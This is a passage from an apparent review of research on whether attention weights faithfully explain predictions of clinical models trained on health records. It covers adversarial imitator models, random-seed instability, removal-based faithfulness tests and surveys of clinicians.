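Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but objected to their search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had treated the weights as freely replaceable, but a trained component of the model computes them from the text, and the other layers have learned to work with that component. Attention was interesting as an explanation because the model had learned to attend to particular words, and swapping in weights from outside breaks that link.

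Wiegreffe and Pinter also thought the search for alternative weights had been too easy. It started over for each text, with 179 weights to adjust in an average film review and only one output to hold steady. No actual model had produced the alternative weights, and nobody had shown that one could. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that attention offers "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation", so a second explanation wouldn't make the first one false even if a model could produce the alternative weights.

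This objection is strong, but it doesn't refute the original result. A developer who tells a clinician that the model predicted diabetes because it attended to certain words is making a claim about this model and this patient. If the same model gives the same output when the attention weights are shifted to other words, that claim is doubtful, whether or not any other model would have produced such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection counts against the broader conclusion that trained attention weights are arbitrary, and they devised four tests of that conclusion.

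**Uniform weights.** Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained each model with equal weights on every word. If a model predicts just as well this way, its learned weights contribute little to its predictions and there is little point in interpreting them. They measured performance by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a model finds more of the true cases and raises fewer false alarms. On two sets of news articles, F1 fell by less than 0.01, so they dropped both from the later tests. The learned weights mattered at least somewhat on the hospital tasks, where F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 for anaemia.

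**Different random seeds.** Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models from different random seeds, the numbers that set a model's random starting values, to see how much the attention weights vary when nobody is trying to change them. The weights varied surprisingly little on short film-review sentences. They were already fairly arbitrary for summaries of patients without diabetes, so it is less impressive that Jain and Wallace's search could rearrange them there.

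**Frozen weights in a simpler model.** In this test, the attention weights from the trained recurrent network were fixed inside a model that processes each word separately. If the weights mark informative words, they should help the simpler model. They did, and the model performed better with them than with weights it learned itself.

**Adversarial training.** Lastly, they trained whole models to imitate the original's predictions while attending to different words. For each text, training minimised

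$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

where $a$ is the imitator and $b$ the original. With two possible answers, TVD (total variation distance) is simply the difference between the two predicted probabilities. A larger $\lambda$ rewards the imitator more for moving its weights away from the original's. Unlike Jain and Wallace's search, this produces one model that has to compute its own weights for every text.

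Such models exist for diabetes and anaemia. One diabetes imitator matched the original's F1 of 0.775 with predictions that differed by 0.015 on average, while its attention weights diverged by 0.41. An anaemia imitator reached an F1 of 0.942 with a divergence of 0.48. When $\lambda$ was zero, so that training did not reward different weights, the divergences were only 0.10 and 0.06, respectively. These imitators illustrate that developers can train a model so that its attention understates what the model uses.

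However, when Wiegreffe and Pinter pushed the diabetes weights almost as far from the original as possible, F1 fell to about 0.64. Summaries of patients with diabetes were again the hardest to manipulate. Wiegreffe and Pinter also ran the frozen-weights test on the imitator models' weights.

| F1 score | Diabetes | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent model with its own attention | 0.775 | 0.938 |
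| Recurrent model with uniform weights | 0.706 | 0.899 |
| Simpler model, uniform weights | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Simpler model, weights it learned itself | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| Simpler model, weights from the recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| Simpler model, weights from an imitator | 0.503 | 0.932 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter read the poor diabetes result as evidence that the attention layer had learned something real in ordinary training that the imitator's weights lacked. But the imitator in the table was an extreme one whose own F1 had dropped to 0.690, and they did not test the milder one that matched the original. Their film-review result supports them better. The imitator predicted as well as the original (0.905 against 0.902), but the simpler model scored only 0.700 with the imitator's weights, compared with 0.905 with the original weights. The anaemia result was the opposite, which they attribute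 to a skewed dataset with a handful of indicative words that even an imitator has trouble avoiding.

The frozen-weights test measures whether the attention weights fall on words that help *some* model predict the outcome, not whether the map is faithful to the model that produced it. The film-review imitator predicted well while its weights fell on unhelpful words, so its map was a poor guide to where its information came from. An ordinary model's map may be better, but the test can't establish that either, because the first model may not have used the words that help a second one. The test does help explain why clinicians so often approve of attention maps. Ordinary training tends to put weight on words associated with the disease, and a clinician would pick those same words.

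Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that alternative weights should give pause to anyone who wants attention to provide one true, faithful account. They add that whether attention counts as explanation depends on whether one wants plausibility or faithfulness. By that standard, their disagreement with Jain and Wallace is mostly about what "explanation" means.

### Where the argument stands now

In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) asked a narrower question, whether attention gives larger weights to the representations that carry the most information about the output, regardless of which words those representations came from. For each dataset, they put the representations with the largest weight in each text into one group, those with the second largest into another, and so on, then estimated how much information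 each group carried about the model's output. In recurrent networks with the kind of attention Jain and Wallace had mainly used, the groups with larger weights tended to be more informative. When the weights were close together, their order indicated little about which representations were more informative.

That finding is compatible with both 2019 papers. Attention can mark an informative position in the network without showing which words or codes supplied the information. Because Wen and colleagues pooled texts by rank, their result describes a tendency across a dataset and can't show whether one patient's map is reliable.

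By 2026, technical papers mostly treat the negative result for raw weights as settled and turn to other methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) states that a model's output does not uniquely identify its attention weights, and that rollout and relevance propagation (which passes the output score backwards through the network) have become the standard methods for transformers. *There is More to Attention* (2025), on image models, filters the attention maps statistically instead of discarding them. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), establishing what caused an output requires intervening on the model as well as inspecting its weights. For clinical predictions, *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* is more favourable and calls attention effective "when leveraged properly", a condition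 that raw weights alone do not meet.

Clinical reviews apply this warning less consistently. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, Wang, Song and Wang (2026) say that attention weights are not feature importance scores and that clinical papers often confuse the two. A few lines later, they credit attention with "genuine interpretability" because one model's weights on brain-wave recordings agreed with what physiologists know about anaesthesia. That agreement shows only that the weights are plausible, so it does not answer their own objection. *Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology* likewise notes that the reliability of attention is debated, then describes attention as highlighting the scans, laboratory trends or chemotherapy cycles "driving a prediction".

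### A thousand versions of one model

Researchers have since studied the random-seed test in its own right. In its largest application to patient data, *When Attention Fails*, Yadav and Subbian (2025) trained 1,000 versions of one recurrent model with attention, each from different random starting values. The models used clinical time series, which are repeated measurements of many variables, to predict death and to sort patients into groups by severity.

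For individual patients, the weights differed significantly from one version to the next. Yadav and Subbian inspected the weights visually and found that the models did not consistently focus on the same variables at the same times. They concluded that attention is unreliable as an interpretability tool for clinical decisions based on such data, and that the inconsistency challenges the assumption that attention is faithful.

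This is a more serious problem for expert review than the Catalan study's finding that different designs can share few of their ten top variables. Readers can see that two designs are different models, but two versions trained from different seeds have the same description in a paper, the same training data and perhaps the same accuracy. A hospital that retrained its model would probably regard the new version as a routine update.

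Other kinds of explanation also change with the seed. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks on standard benchmarks of sounds, digits and images. In each pool they varied the starting values, the order of the training data, the random switching-off of units during training, or all three. Among the models with close to the best accuracy, they took pairs that gave the same answer for the same input and compared their top features under four attribution methods. On the tabular data, changing the starting values generally reduced the overlap in top features most. The differences were smaller on images.

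Other attribution methods can add their own instability. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) varied the model's seed and the seed of the SHAP calculation separately. The model's seed generally caused more of the disagreement between explanations on two smaller datasets, and the SHAP seed caused more on two larger ones. Attention avoids variation from the calculation itself, because a trained model normally computes the same weights each time for the same record.

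The variation in explanations seems to depend on the task in a way that fits the diabetes result. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, fine-tuned 200 language models per dataset from different seeds and compared relevance-propagation explanations from 100 equally accurate ones. When every sentence contained either "John" or "James" and the name determined the class, the explanations were almost identical across models. They then replaced "James" with random words, so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class. For that class, the average correlation between one model's explanation and the mean of the others fell to around 0.7.

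Maps should therefore be fairly stable for a diagnosis that a single code identifies, at least in patients who have the code. Death in intensive care has no such marker, and a model can predict it from many overlapping signs, so Yadav and Subbian's results are about what one would expect. *Explainability from Training with Applications to TCR-Epitope Prediction* (2026), however, reports similar explanations from three seeds for each of two models of how immune receptors recognise their targets, although three seeds are few compared with a thousand.

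### What disagreement between seeds does and does not imply

Yadav and Subbian's finding affects how long a clinician's approval remains valid. If retraining changes what the attention maps highlight, a panel's verdict on one version's maps is weak evidence about the next version's, and the panel has to repeat its review whenever the developers retrain the model. This holds even if every map is perfectly faithful.

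Their inference about faithfulness is less secure. Suppose two models trained from different seeds both give the invented patient a 0.30 probability of heart failure, but one relies mainly on furosemide and the other on breathlessness. The two codes carry much the same information, so the models can predict equally well. If each map highlights the code its model uses, the maps disagree but both are faithful. A developer could confirm this by deleting furosemide from the record, which should lower the first model's output and leave the second's nearly unchanged.

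Maps can also disagree when each visit contributes the same amount in both models, because a map leaves out the values that the weights multiply. Suppose one version of RETAIN gives two visits weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and values of 0.25 and 1.0, while another version gives them weights of 0.2 and 0.8 and values of 1.0 and 0.25. Each visit contributes 0.2 in both versions, but the first map gives more weight to the first visit and the second map gives more to the second.

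| | Weights | Values | Contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.25, 1.0 | 0.2, 0.2 |
| Version B | 0.2, 0.8 | 1.0, 0.25 | 0.2, 0.2 |

The two maps highlight opposite visits, but in both versions each visit contributes 0.2 to a total of 0.4. Here the disagreement does expose a fault in the maps, since both make the visits look unequal when their contributions are equal. (The versions are still not interchangeable, because deleting a visit would affect them differently.) So the weights alone can't show whether two models used different information or reached the same sum in different ways. Apicella and colleagues similarly warn that low overlap in their own results is not conclusive evidence of different causal mechanisms.

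Some versions may have failed to learn. In *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework*, four of five training runs on MIMIC data scored around 0.93 for predicting death. The fifth scored 0.61, having learned little more than the average risk. A failed run's attention map will differ from the others, so studies that vary the random seed need to compare models that predict about equally well, as Loncour and colleagues did.

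Perfect agreement would not have shown that the maps were faithful either. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) examined a detector of fake speech whose attention map, spread over thirteen layers of a speech model, hardly changed when the researchers resampled the recordings 200 times. They then removed each layer in turn to check whether the layers with larger weights mattered more. Those layers did matter more in one of two test conditions, but in the other the researchers found no grounds for calling the map faithful, even though it was stable. Retraining is a harsher test than resampling recordings, but it could also produce stable maps that are not faithful. If a model's design favours recent visits whatever they contain, a thousand retrained versions might all highlight the last visit because of that design, not because of anything in the patient's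 record.

To test whether attention maps are faithful across seeds, researchers would have to intervene on the model trained from each seed, for example by removing the codes its map highlights and measuring how much its prediction falls. If the predictions fell as the maps implied, the disagreement between maps would reflect real differences between the models; otherwise, it would reflect faults in the maps.

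Unstable maps also make it easier to pass an expert review by luck. Suppose a reviewer would find the maps from 30 percent of the versions convincing. If the versions vary independently, a developer who trains ten has a 97 percent chance of getting at least one convincing map ($1 - 0.7^{10}$). If the developer shows the reviewer only that map, the approval reflects how the map was selected.

Apicella and colleagues recommend training several models and reporting how often each feature ranks among the top few. Reviewers of health-record models could receive these figures with the attention map. A code that ranks in the top ten in 95 of 100 models is more useful for a clinician to assess than one that ranks there in 12, because the clinician's opinion will probably still apply after the next retraining.

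## Tests that remove the highlighted codes

To check whether a model used the highlighted codes, a developer can delete them from the record, run the model again and measure how much the prediction changes. The test needs neither a clinician nor a second trained model. The developer must decide how to represent the record without the deleted codes, and this choice can change which explanation method scores best.

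### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Suppose a model gives a patient a 0.80 probability of dying in hospital, and an explanation highlights five of the twenty codes in the record. The developer runs the model twice more. Without the five highlighted codes the probability is 0.35, and with only those five it is 0.74.

Write $f(x)$ for the prediction from the full record, $f(x \setminus H)$ for the prediction without the highlighted codes $H$, and $f(H)$ for the prediction from those codes alone. Then

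$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus H) = 0.80 - 0.35 = 0.45$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(H) = 0.80 - 0.74 = 0.06$$

A large comprehensiveness means that the other fifteen codes could not make up for the loss. A small sufficiency means that the five highlighted codes almost reproduce the prediction by themselves. (The name is unfortunate, since a lower sufficiency score is better.)

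*A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* combines the two by multiplying comprehensiveness by one minus sufficiency, which gives 0.45 × 0.94 = 0.42 for this patient. The combined score is convenient for ranking methods, but methods with different results can get the same score. An explanation with a comprehensiveness of 0.60 and a sufficiency of 0.30 would also score 0.42, although its codes alone would give a probability of only 0.50.

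Both measures depend on how many codes the explanation highlights. If it highlighted all twenty, sufficiency would be a perfect 0, and comprehensiveness would compare the model's prediction for the full record with its prediction for an empty one. Researchers therefore compare methods at the same number or share of highlighted inputs, and often repeat the test at several shares.

### Why the test needs random highlights

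A drop of 0.45 is hard to interpret by itself, because deleting a quarter of a record may change a prediction whichever codes are deleted. The usual remedy is to run the same test on five codes chosen at random. If deleting the random codes lowers the probability only to 0.74, and keeping only those codes gives 0.45, the random explanation has a comprehensiveness of 0.06, a sufficiency of 0.35 and a combined score of 0.04, which is far worse than the real highlights.

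But suppose that deleting random codes lowers the probability to 0.38. The comprehensiveness of random highlights is then 0.42, nearly the same as the 0.45 for the real ones, so most of the drop comes from losing a quarter of the record. A single random draw could include an important code by chance, so researchers need to average over many draws or many patients.

### Gradient-weighted attention on hospital data

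*A Practical Guide* used this measure to compare six explanation methods on MIMIC-IV. The models used diagnosis codes and laboratory results to predict death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). For each task, the team trained a recurrent model called StageNet, a version of StageNet with an added attention layer, and a transformer, giving nine model-task pairs. They applied the explanation methods to about 1,000 randomly chosen cases per task.

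One of the six methods was Chefer's gradient-weighted attention, which applies only to the six pairings whose model has attention. Another was Integrated Gradients, which starts from a reference record $x^0$ and moves it in small steps towards the patient's actual record $x$, adding up how strongly the output responds to each input on the way:

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x_i^0)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x^0 + t\,(x - x^0)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

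The scores for all inputs sum to the difference between the predictions for the two records. SHAP estimates each input's average effect across many combinations of the other inputs. LIME fits a simple linear model to predictions for altered copies of the record. DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activity for the record with its activity for a reference input, and GIM adjusts gradients to account for attention self-repair.

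| Method | Beat random highlights | Beat Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 9 of 9 | – |
| SHAP | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| GIM | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

LIME did worse than random highlights in three of nine pairings, which should worry anyone who shows its output to clinicians. The benchmark used only 200 altered copies per explanation, though, and LIME might do better with more. More copies would take longer, and the team estimated that LIME would already need 64 hours, and SHAP 300 hours, to explain all 137,778 cases in the mortality data. Gradient-weighted attention was about fifteen times faster than Integrated Gradients.

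The result against random highlights is stronger than the one against Integrated Gradients. If each pairing were a coin toss between two equally good methods, a given method would win all six about 2 percent of the time and at least four about 34 percent of the time. The pairings are also not independent, because they share patients and designs. Counting wins also ignores their size, and the paper reports that Integrated Gradients was close behind when it did not come first.

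Some of the models predicted poorly. The length-of-stay transformer was right for 24 percent of cases, against 58 or 59 percent for the other two models, and the paper attributes gradient-weighted attention doing worse than DeepLIFT, LIME and SHAP to this low accuracy. For ketoacidosis, accuracy was above 99.5 percent but F1 was between 0.06 and 0.17, which implies that fewer than five in 1,000 cases had the condition. The ketoacidosis results are therefore almost entirely about how the models reach a prediction of "no".

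The six methods did not include raw attention, which developers usually show to clinicians. The benchmark doesn't support maps of last-layer attention weights, because multiplying those weights by the gradient can change which codes rank first.

### Raw attention under the same kind of test

Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested raw attention in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*. They used data from the first 48 hours of intensive care in MIMIC-IV and its predecessor MIMIC-III, covering about 135 vital signs, laboratory tests and treatments. Their models predicted death in hospital, readmission within 30 days, and a stay of more than a week.

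They built their own explanation method on a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's internal representations from a few reusable patterns. Each of its 1,280 patterns covers a small number of clinical variables during up to four periods of the stay. A separate component selects the patterns that matter most for a patient's prediction.

Yeo and colleagues compared methods by removing increasing shares of the top-ranked entries and summarising comprehensiveness across these shares in one number, where higher is better. For a transformer that predicted readmission on MIMIC-III, raw attention scored 0.056, Integrated Gradients 0.051, the new method 0.106 and random highlights 0.001. Attention clearly marked entries that this model used, about as well as Integrated Gradients did.

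The result did not carry over to closely related models. When the same design predicted readmission on MIMIC-IV, attention scored lower than Integrated Gradients, at 0.044 against 0.074. On MIMIC-III, the team also trained a version that had first learned to forecast measurements. Its attention scored 0.005, barely above the 0.003 for random highlights, while Integrated Gradients scored 0.068. A clinician could not have told from the published descriptions of these transformers that the attention map was informative for one and close to useless for another.

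Attention did better in HyMaTE, the model whose attention weights peaked at certain blood-pressure readings of a man who died in intensive care. In the version that Yeo and colleagues trained, attention scored 0.096 for predicting death on MIMIC-III, against 0.085 for Integrated Gradients and 0.003 for random highlights. This supports looking at HyMaTE's attention, but the scores are averages over many patients and do not show that the map for that one man is reliable.

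The new method's advantage should be discounted somewhat, because its training objective was close to the tests themselves. Its selecting component was trained to choose patterns that reproduced the model's prediction on their own and weakened it when left out, which are versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness. This can't fully explain the advantage, because the same training objective scored only 0.038 when the team applied it directly to the model's internal representations, without the patterns. On a model called STraTS, the new method did no better than attention.

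### How the replacement changes the ranking

Yeo and colleagues removed entries by deleting them, replacing each value with the variable's median, or replacing it with the same patient's nearest other reading. They preferred the third method, which they considered closest to a realistic patient, and the scores above come from it. The scores for attention and Integrated Gradients, averaged over tasks and datasets, were as follows.

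| Model | Entry deleted | Typical value | Patient's nearest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.191 / 0.112 | 0.085 / 0.100 | 0.053 / 0.060 |
| Transformer, trained first to forecast | 0.068 / 0.061 | 0.033 / 0.086 | 0.019 / 0.051 |
| HyMaTE | 0.143 / 0.066 | 0.082 / 0.098 | 0.051 / 0.049 |
| STraTS | 0.038 / 0.095 | 0.019 / 0.106 | 0.016 / 0.067 |

The first number in each cell is for attention and the second for Integrated Gradients. With deletion, attention did better on three of the four models. With typical values it did worse on all four, and on STraTS it scored below random highlights (0.019 against 0.025). Because both tests are standard, a developer could defend or attack attention maps by choosing which one to report.

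The reversal probably arises because the tests remove different things. Deleting a lactate result removes both the number and the fact that staff ordered the test, whereas replacing it with a typical value removes only the number. The team also used typical values as the reference for Integrated Gradients, after finding that they gave better results than a blank reference. The method's scores therefore measure how much an unusual value matters, which is what the typical-value test checks. Attention may respond more to whether a measurement is present.

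Attention does worse on sufficiency. For the forecasting-trained transformer predicting death on MIMIC-III, keeping only the tenth of entries with the most attention moved the prediction by 0.250, compared with 0.051 for a random tenth. Testing comprehensiveness alone would have missed this weakness, because the same attention ranking beat random highlights on that measure, 0.036 to 0.003. A random tenth probably covers more variables and more hours of the stay, while the most-attended entries may cluster on a few.

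The methods whose highlights looked most medically sensible didn't always do best under removal. Yeo and colleagues compared each method's top entries with a standard score of organ failure. On STraTS, WinIT agreed best with that score (0.621, where 0.5 is guessing) but scored 0.032 for comprehensiveness. Integrated Gradients agreed less well (0.577) and had a higher comprehensiveness score (0.067).

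### Highlights that pushed the other way

Comprehensiveness can be high even if the darkest code on the map lowered the predicted probability. Suppose the darkest of the five highlighted codes is a heart drug, and deleting it alone raises the predicted probability of death from 0.80 to 0.86. Deleting all five still lowers the probability to 0.35, because the other four outweigh the drug. The comprehensiveness is 0.45, as before, but a clinician reading the map would naturally assume that the drug was the main reason the model predicted death.

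Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) devised a check for such errors in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*. They removed the input with the largest explanation score and recorded a violation if the prediction changed in the opposite direction from the one the score's sign implied. Attention weights are always positive, so a violation for attention means removing the most-attended input made the model more confident in its answer. They averaged over three ways of removing an input and tested nine explanation methods on text and on questions about images.

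| Share of violations | Restaurant and shop reviews | News topics | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Attention × size of gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |

Guessing the direction at random would give a share of 0.50, so attention did better than chance but was often wrong. Multiplying attention by the gradient removed most of the errors. The scores in the third row also have no sign, yet they produced fewer violations than attention. Part of the improvement must therefore come from picking a better top input, not only from labelling its direction.

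Counting these cases as errors is a little harsh, since attention weights have no sign to show whether a word supports or opposes a prediction, but readers tend to assume one. In one review that mentioned both "good service" and "horrible garbage", the weights could not distinguish the words that supported the model's negative prediction from those that opposed it.

Liu and colleagues also found that cases with and without violations had very similar sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores. Those measures remove many inputs at once, so an error in the top-ranked input has little effect on the score. Violations became more common as the researchers added layers to the models, which suggests that deep health-record transformers may be prone to them. Nobody seems to have run the test on health records, and the rates found for reviews and images should not be assumed to apply there. Running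 it would take little computation, with one extra prediction per patient for each way of removing the code.

### Comparing attention with SHAP

Some developers compare an attention map with another explanation instead of testing either on the model. For example, *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning* (Taparugssanagorn, Särestöniemi and colleagues, 2026) compares attention with SHAP for a model that predicts sepsis up to six hours ahead, using a public dataset of 40,336 intensive-care patients. Both emphasised heart rate, average arterial pressure, oxygen saturation and lactate, but they partly disagreed about glucose, white cell count, breathing rate and temperature.

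The researchers describe attention as a sign of the model's focus, not a causal explanation. They suggest that attention sometimes favoured vital signs because staff record them often, while SHAP gave more importance to laboratory values that directly changed the predicted risk. They treat agreement between the two methods as support for the interpretation, but do not treat disagreement as a sign of failure. This rule is too generous because no outcome could count against the attention map.

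It is also unclear what the attention scores refer to. Taparugssanagorn and colleagues describe cutting each 48-hour record into twelve four-hour tokens, each holding all the variables. Attention over these tokens can favour a period of the stay but cannot weight heart rate separately. Elsewhere they contradict this by describing each token as one clinical variable, and they report that heart rate received 0.214 of the attention. The study did remove parts of the model and of its input to see how accuracy changed, but this shows how much the model's overall accuracy depends on those parts, not whether one patient's highlights were right.

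Agreement between methods can also depend heavily on how many top factors are compared. In *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*, Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023) used SHAP and another attribution method to explain models of deterioration and readmission at Australian hospitals. For deterioration, all the methods agreed on a patient's top factor 84 percent of the time, on the top two 20 percent, and on the top three less than 3 percent. For readmission, they agreed on the top factor 55 percent of the time and on the top two less than 1 percent. Clinicians usually see five or ten highlights, far more than the one factor on which the methods usually agreed.

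SHAP is therefore a poor standard for judging attention. It beat random highlights in every pairing in *A Practical Guide*, so it is reasonable as a second check, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. The removal tests at least compare a highlight with what the model does.

### Records that resemble no real patient

Removal tests can also mislead, because deleting codes can leave an unrealistic record. Suppose the highlighted codes are type 2 diabetes and metformin, and the developer deletes both but leaves the yearly diabetic eye checks and the repeated blood-sugar tests. Few real patients have such a record, and the model was not trained to produce a sensible output for one. If the predicted probability falls from 0.80 to 0.35, the cause may be the missing diabetes codes, the unusual record that remains, or both.

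Comparison with random highlights only partly controls for the oddness of records with codes deleted, because removing a set of closely related codes makes a record odder than removing scattered, unrelated ones. The real highlights could therefore outperform the random ones partly because removing them leaves a stranger record. The problem grows with the share of codes removed, so it is greater in the sufficiency test, which may keep only a tenth of the record.

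Yadav and Subbian (2025), in *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, applied 14 interpretability methods to a model that predicts circulatory failure every five minutes from 231 variables. A week's stay contains 465,696 data points, each a combination of a variable and a time. Methods that removed these points one by one produced maps resembling random noise, and the researchers judged that such removal breaks the continuity of the record. Some removal-based maps also gave importance to readings taken after the prediction. The model did not have access to those readings, so the scores cannot reflect how it made the prediction, and a developer can spot this error without medical knowledge.

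Yadav and Subbian recommend methods that learn which parts of the record to mask, with a penalty for maps that change abruptly over time. They illustrated the failures with two patients but did not measure which method best matched the model's behaviour. Yeo and colleagues ran one of the recommended methods, DynaMask, through their nearest-reading test, and it scored below Integrated Gradients on all five of their models. They had to adapt DynaMask to irregular records, which may have lowered its scores. Still, a smooth map is easier for a clinician to accept even though its smoothness is not evidence that the model used what the map shows.

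### A missing code carries meaning

Removing a laboratory test from a health record does more than shorten it, as removing a word would shorten a film review. The record now describes a patient for whom nobody ordered the test, and models learn what a missing test usually implies. In the deterioration data of Brankovic and colleagues, the number of vital signs staff had recorded was among the top five factors in three of four rankings. For readmission, the number of different laboratory tests was among the top three in all four.

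A deletion can therefore lower a prediction for two reasons. If a developer deletes an abnormal lactate result, the model loses evidence of poor circulation and gains evidence that the doctors weren't worried. The measured comprehensiveness combines both effects. Replacing the result with a typical value avoids the second effect but gives the model a normal result, which is evidence of health. None of the usual replacements is equivalent to an unknown result.

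### Two codes that carry the same information

The 68-year-old woman with breathlessness and furosemide in the earlier example had a predicted heart failure risk of 0.30. If the model draws the same information from both codes, either one alone would be nearly enough to produce that prediction.

| Codes in the record | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Full record | 0.30 |
| Without furosemide | 0.28 |
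| Without breathlessness | 0.28 |
| Without either | 0.12 |
| Only furosemide | 0.27 |

An explanation that highlights only furosemide has a comprehensiveness of 0.02 and a sufficiency of 0.03. The combined score is 0.02 × 0.97, or about 0.02, which makes the explanation look poor even though furosemide alone nearly reproduces the model's prediction. Reporting the two measures separately is more useful here, because low values on both suggest that something else in the record duplicates the highlighted code.

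Highlighting both codes raises comprehensiveness to 0.18, so developers should delete related codes as a group as well as one at a time. A clinician is well placed to decide which codes belong together. Brankovic and colleagues cite work showing that common forms of SHAP can also give incorrect explanations when inputs are strongly correlated, so switching to SHAP does not avoid the problem.

### Training the model for the test

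Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that the fault lies in how developers train models. They object that developers usually add explanations afterwards, to models whose training did nothing to tie explanations to how the model computes its output. On this view, the models in the removal tests described so far were never taught what a missing input means, so their responses to removal are a by-product and shouldn't count as evidence about their reasoning.

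Their remedy is to make removal part of training. They train their language model, Steerling-8B, to restore text in which a special marker hides anywhere from none to all of the words. The model learns to treat the marker as a position with no information. When someone later hides a word to test its importance, the input is of the kind the model saw throughout training.

Nobody has yet shown that this works for health records, but it would suit them well. A developer could hide random codes behind a marker while training the model to predict heart failure. The model would then have two different inputs for "nobody prescribed furosemide" and "we don't know whether anybody did", and the test could use the second. This would deal with the missing lactate result and with much of the strangeness of a record full of holes. (BEHRT's early training on hidden diagnoses is a start, but it came before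 the prediction task.)

Retraining the model on records with some codes removed would not solve the problem of duplicate codes, and might make it worse. The model would learn to fill gaps, so it would infer the removed furosemide code from the breathlessness code and change its prediction even less. The developer would also be testing a new model. If a hospital already uses one trained only on complete records, results from the retrained version do not apply to the hospital's model.

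Deleting one code from a record of several hundred often leaves a record that could belong to a real patient, so an ordinary model's response to it is good evidence. Taken strictly, the argument of Madsen and colleagues would reject even this evidence. It applies most strongly to tests that remove half the record or keep a tenth of it. Comparing several replacements for the removed codes, as Yeo and colleagues did, shows how much a result depends on the choice of replacement.

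### Passing the test with a bad model

If a highlighted code passes all of these tests, the model depended on it, but the model may still be dangerous. For example, if a network has learned the pneumonia project's rule that asthma lowers the risk of death, deleting asthma from a patient's record would raise the predicted risk, correctly confirming that the network used the rule. A model that predicts death from diagnosis codes finalised after discharge would probably do very well on these tests, because deleting "cardiac arrest" and "brain death" should sharply lower its predicted risk. Shortcuts are often strong, simple signals, which are the easiest for an explanation to find and for a removal test to confirm.

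But a developer can use removal to check for a suspected shortcut. To find out whether a sepsis model responds to the lactate result or to the doctor's decision to order the test, the developer can first change the result to a normal value and keep the order, then delete both. If the predicted probability of sepsis hardly changes after the first step but falls after the second, the model is relying mainly on the order.

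## Experiments and surveys with clinicians who were shown explanations

Developers show clinicians explanations to help them decide when to rely on a prediction. Removal tests cannot measure whether explanations do this, so researchers need experiments with people. Surveys of which explanations clinicians like are more common than experiments in which the model is sometimes wrong, and the two can give conflicting results.

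### Which explanations clinicians prefer

Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, surveyed 32 American clinicians, more than three-quarters of them nurses. The researchers trained UmlsBERT, a version of BERT adapted to medical text, to predict from admission notes whether intensive-care patients would die in hospital. Each participant saw four explanations. An attention map highlighted the 30 percent of words with the largest weights. LIME coloured words by whether they counted towards death or survival. A retrieval system showed the three most similar past patients, and a written rationale gave reasons for and against the predicted outcome.

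Fifteen participants ranked the written rationales first, twelve ranked LIME first, and none ranked attention first. Twenty-one complained that the attention highlights had little to do with the outcome, and several disliked seeing words such as "of" and "with" highlighted. But one participant approved of the highlights on "cardiac" and "received CPR", "because my brain thinks those are important too".

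In a larger study, *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) recruited 39 nurses and physicians at two American health systems. Their recurrent network used structured records, with 55 measurements and patient details recorded over time, to predict death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. For each of five synthetic patients, participants saw three explanations: an attribution from Integrated Gradients, a counterfactual (which readings would have to change for the patient to leave the high-risk group) and a rule (which readings were enough to keep the patient in it). The study did not include attention maps.

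Participants rated how much they agreed with statements about each explanation, on a scale from −2 to +2. They also ranked the five measurements they thought most important, and could change the ranking after each explanation.

| Average response | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| It increased my trust in the prediction | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| It increased my understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
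| I understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Number of measurements ranked differently afterwards | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

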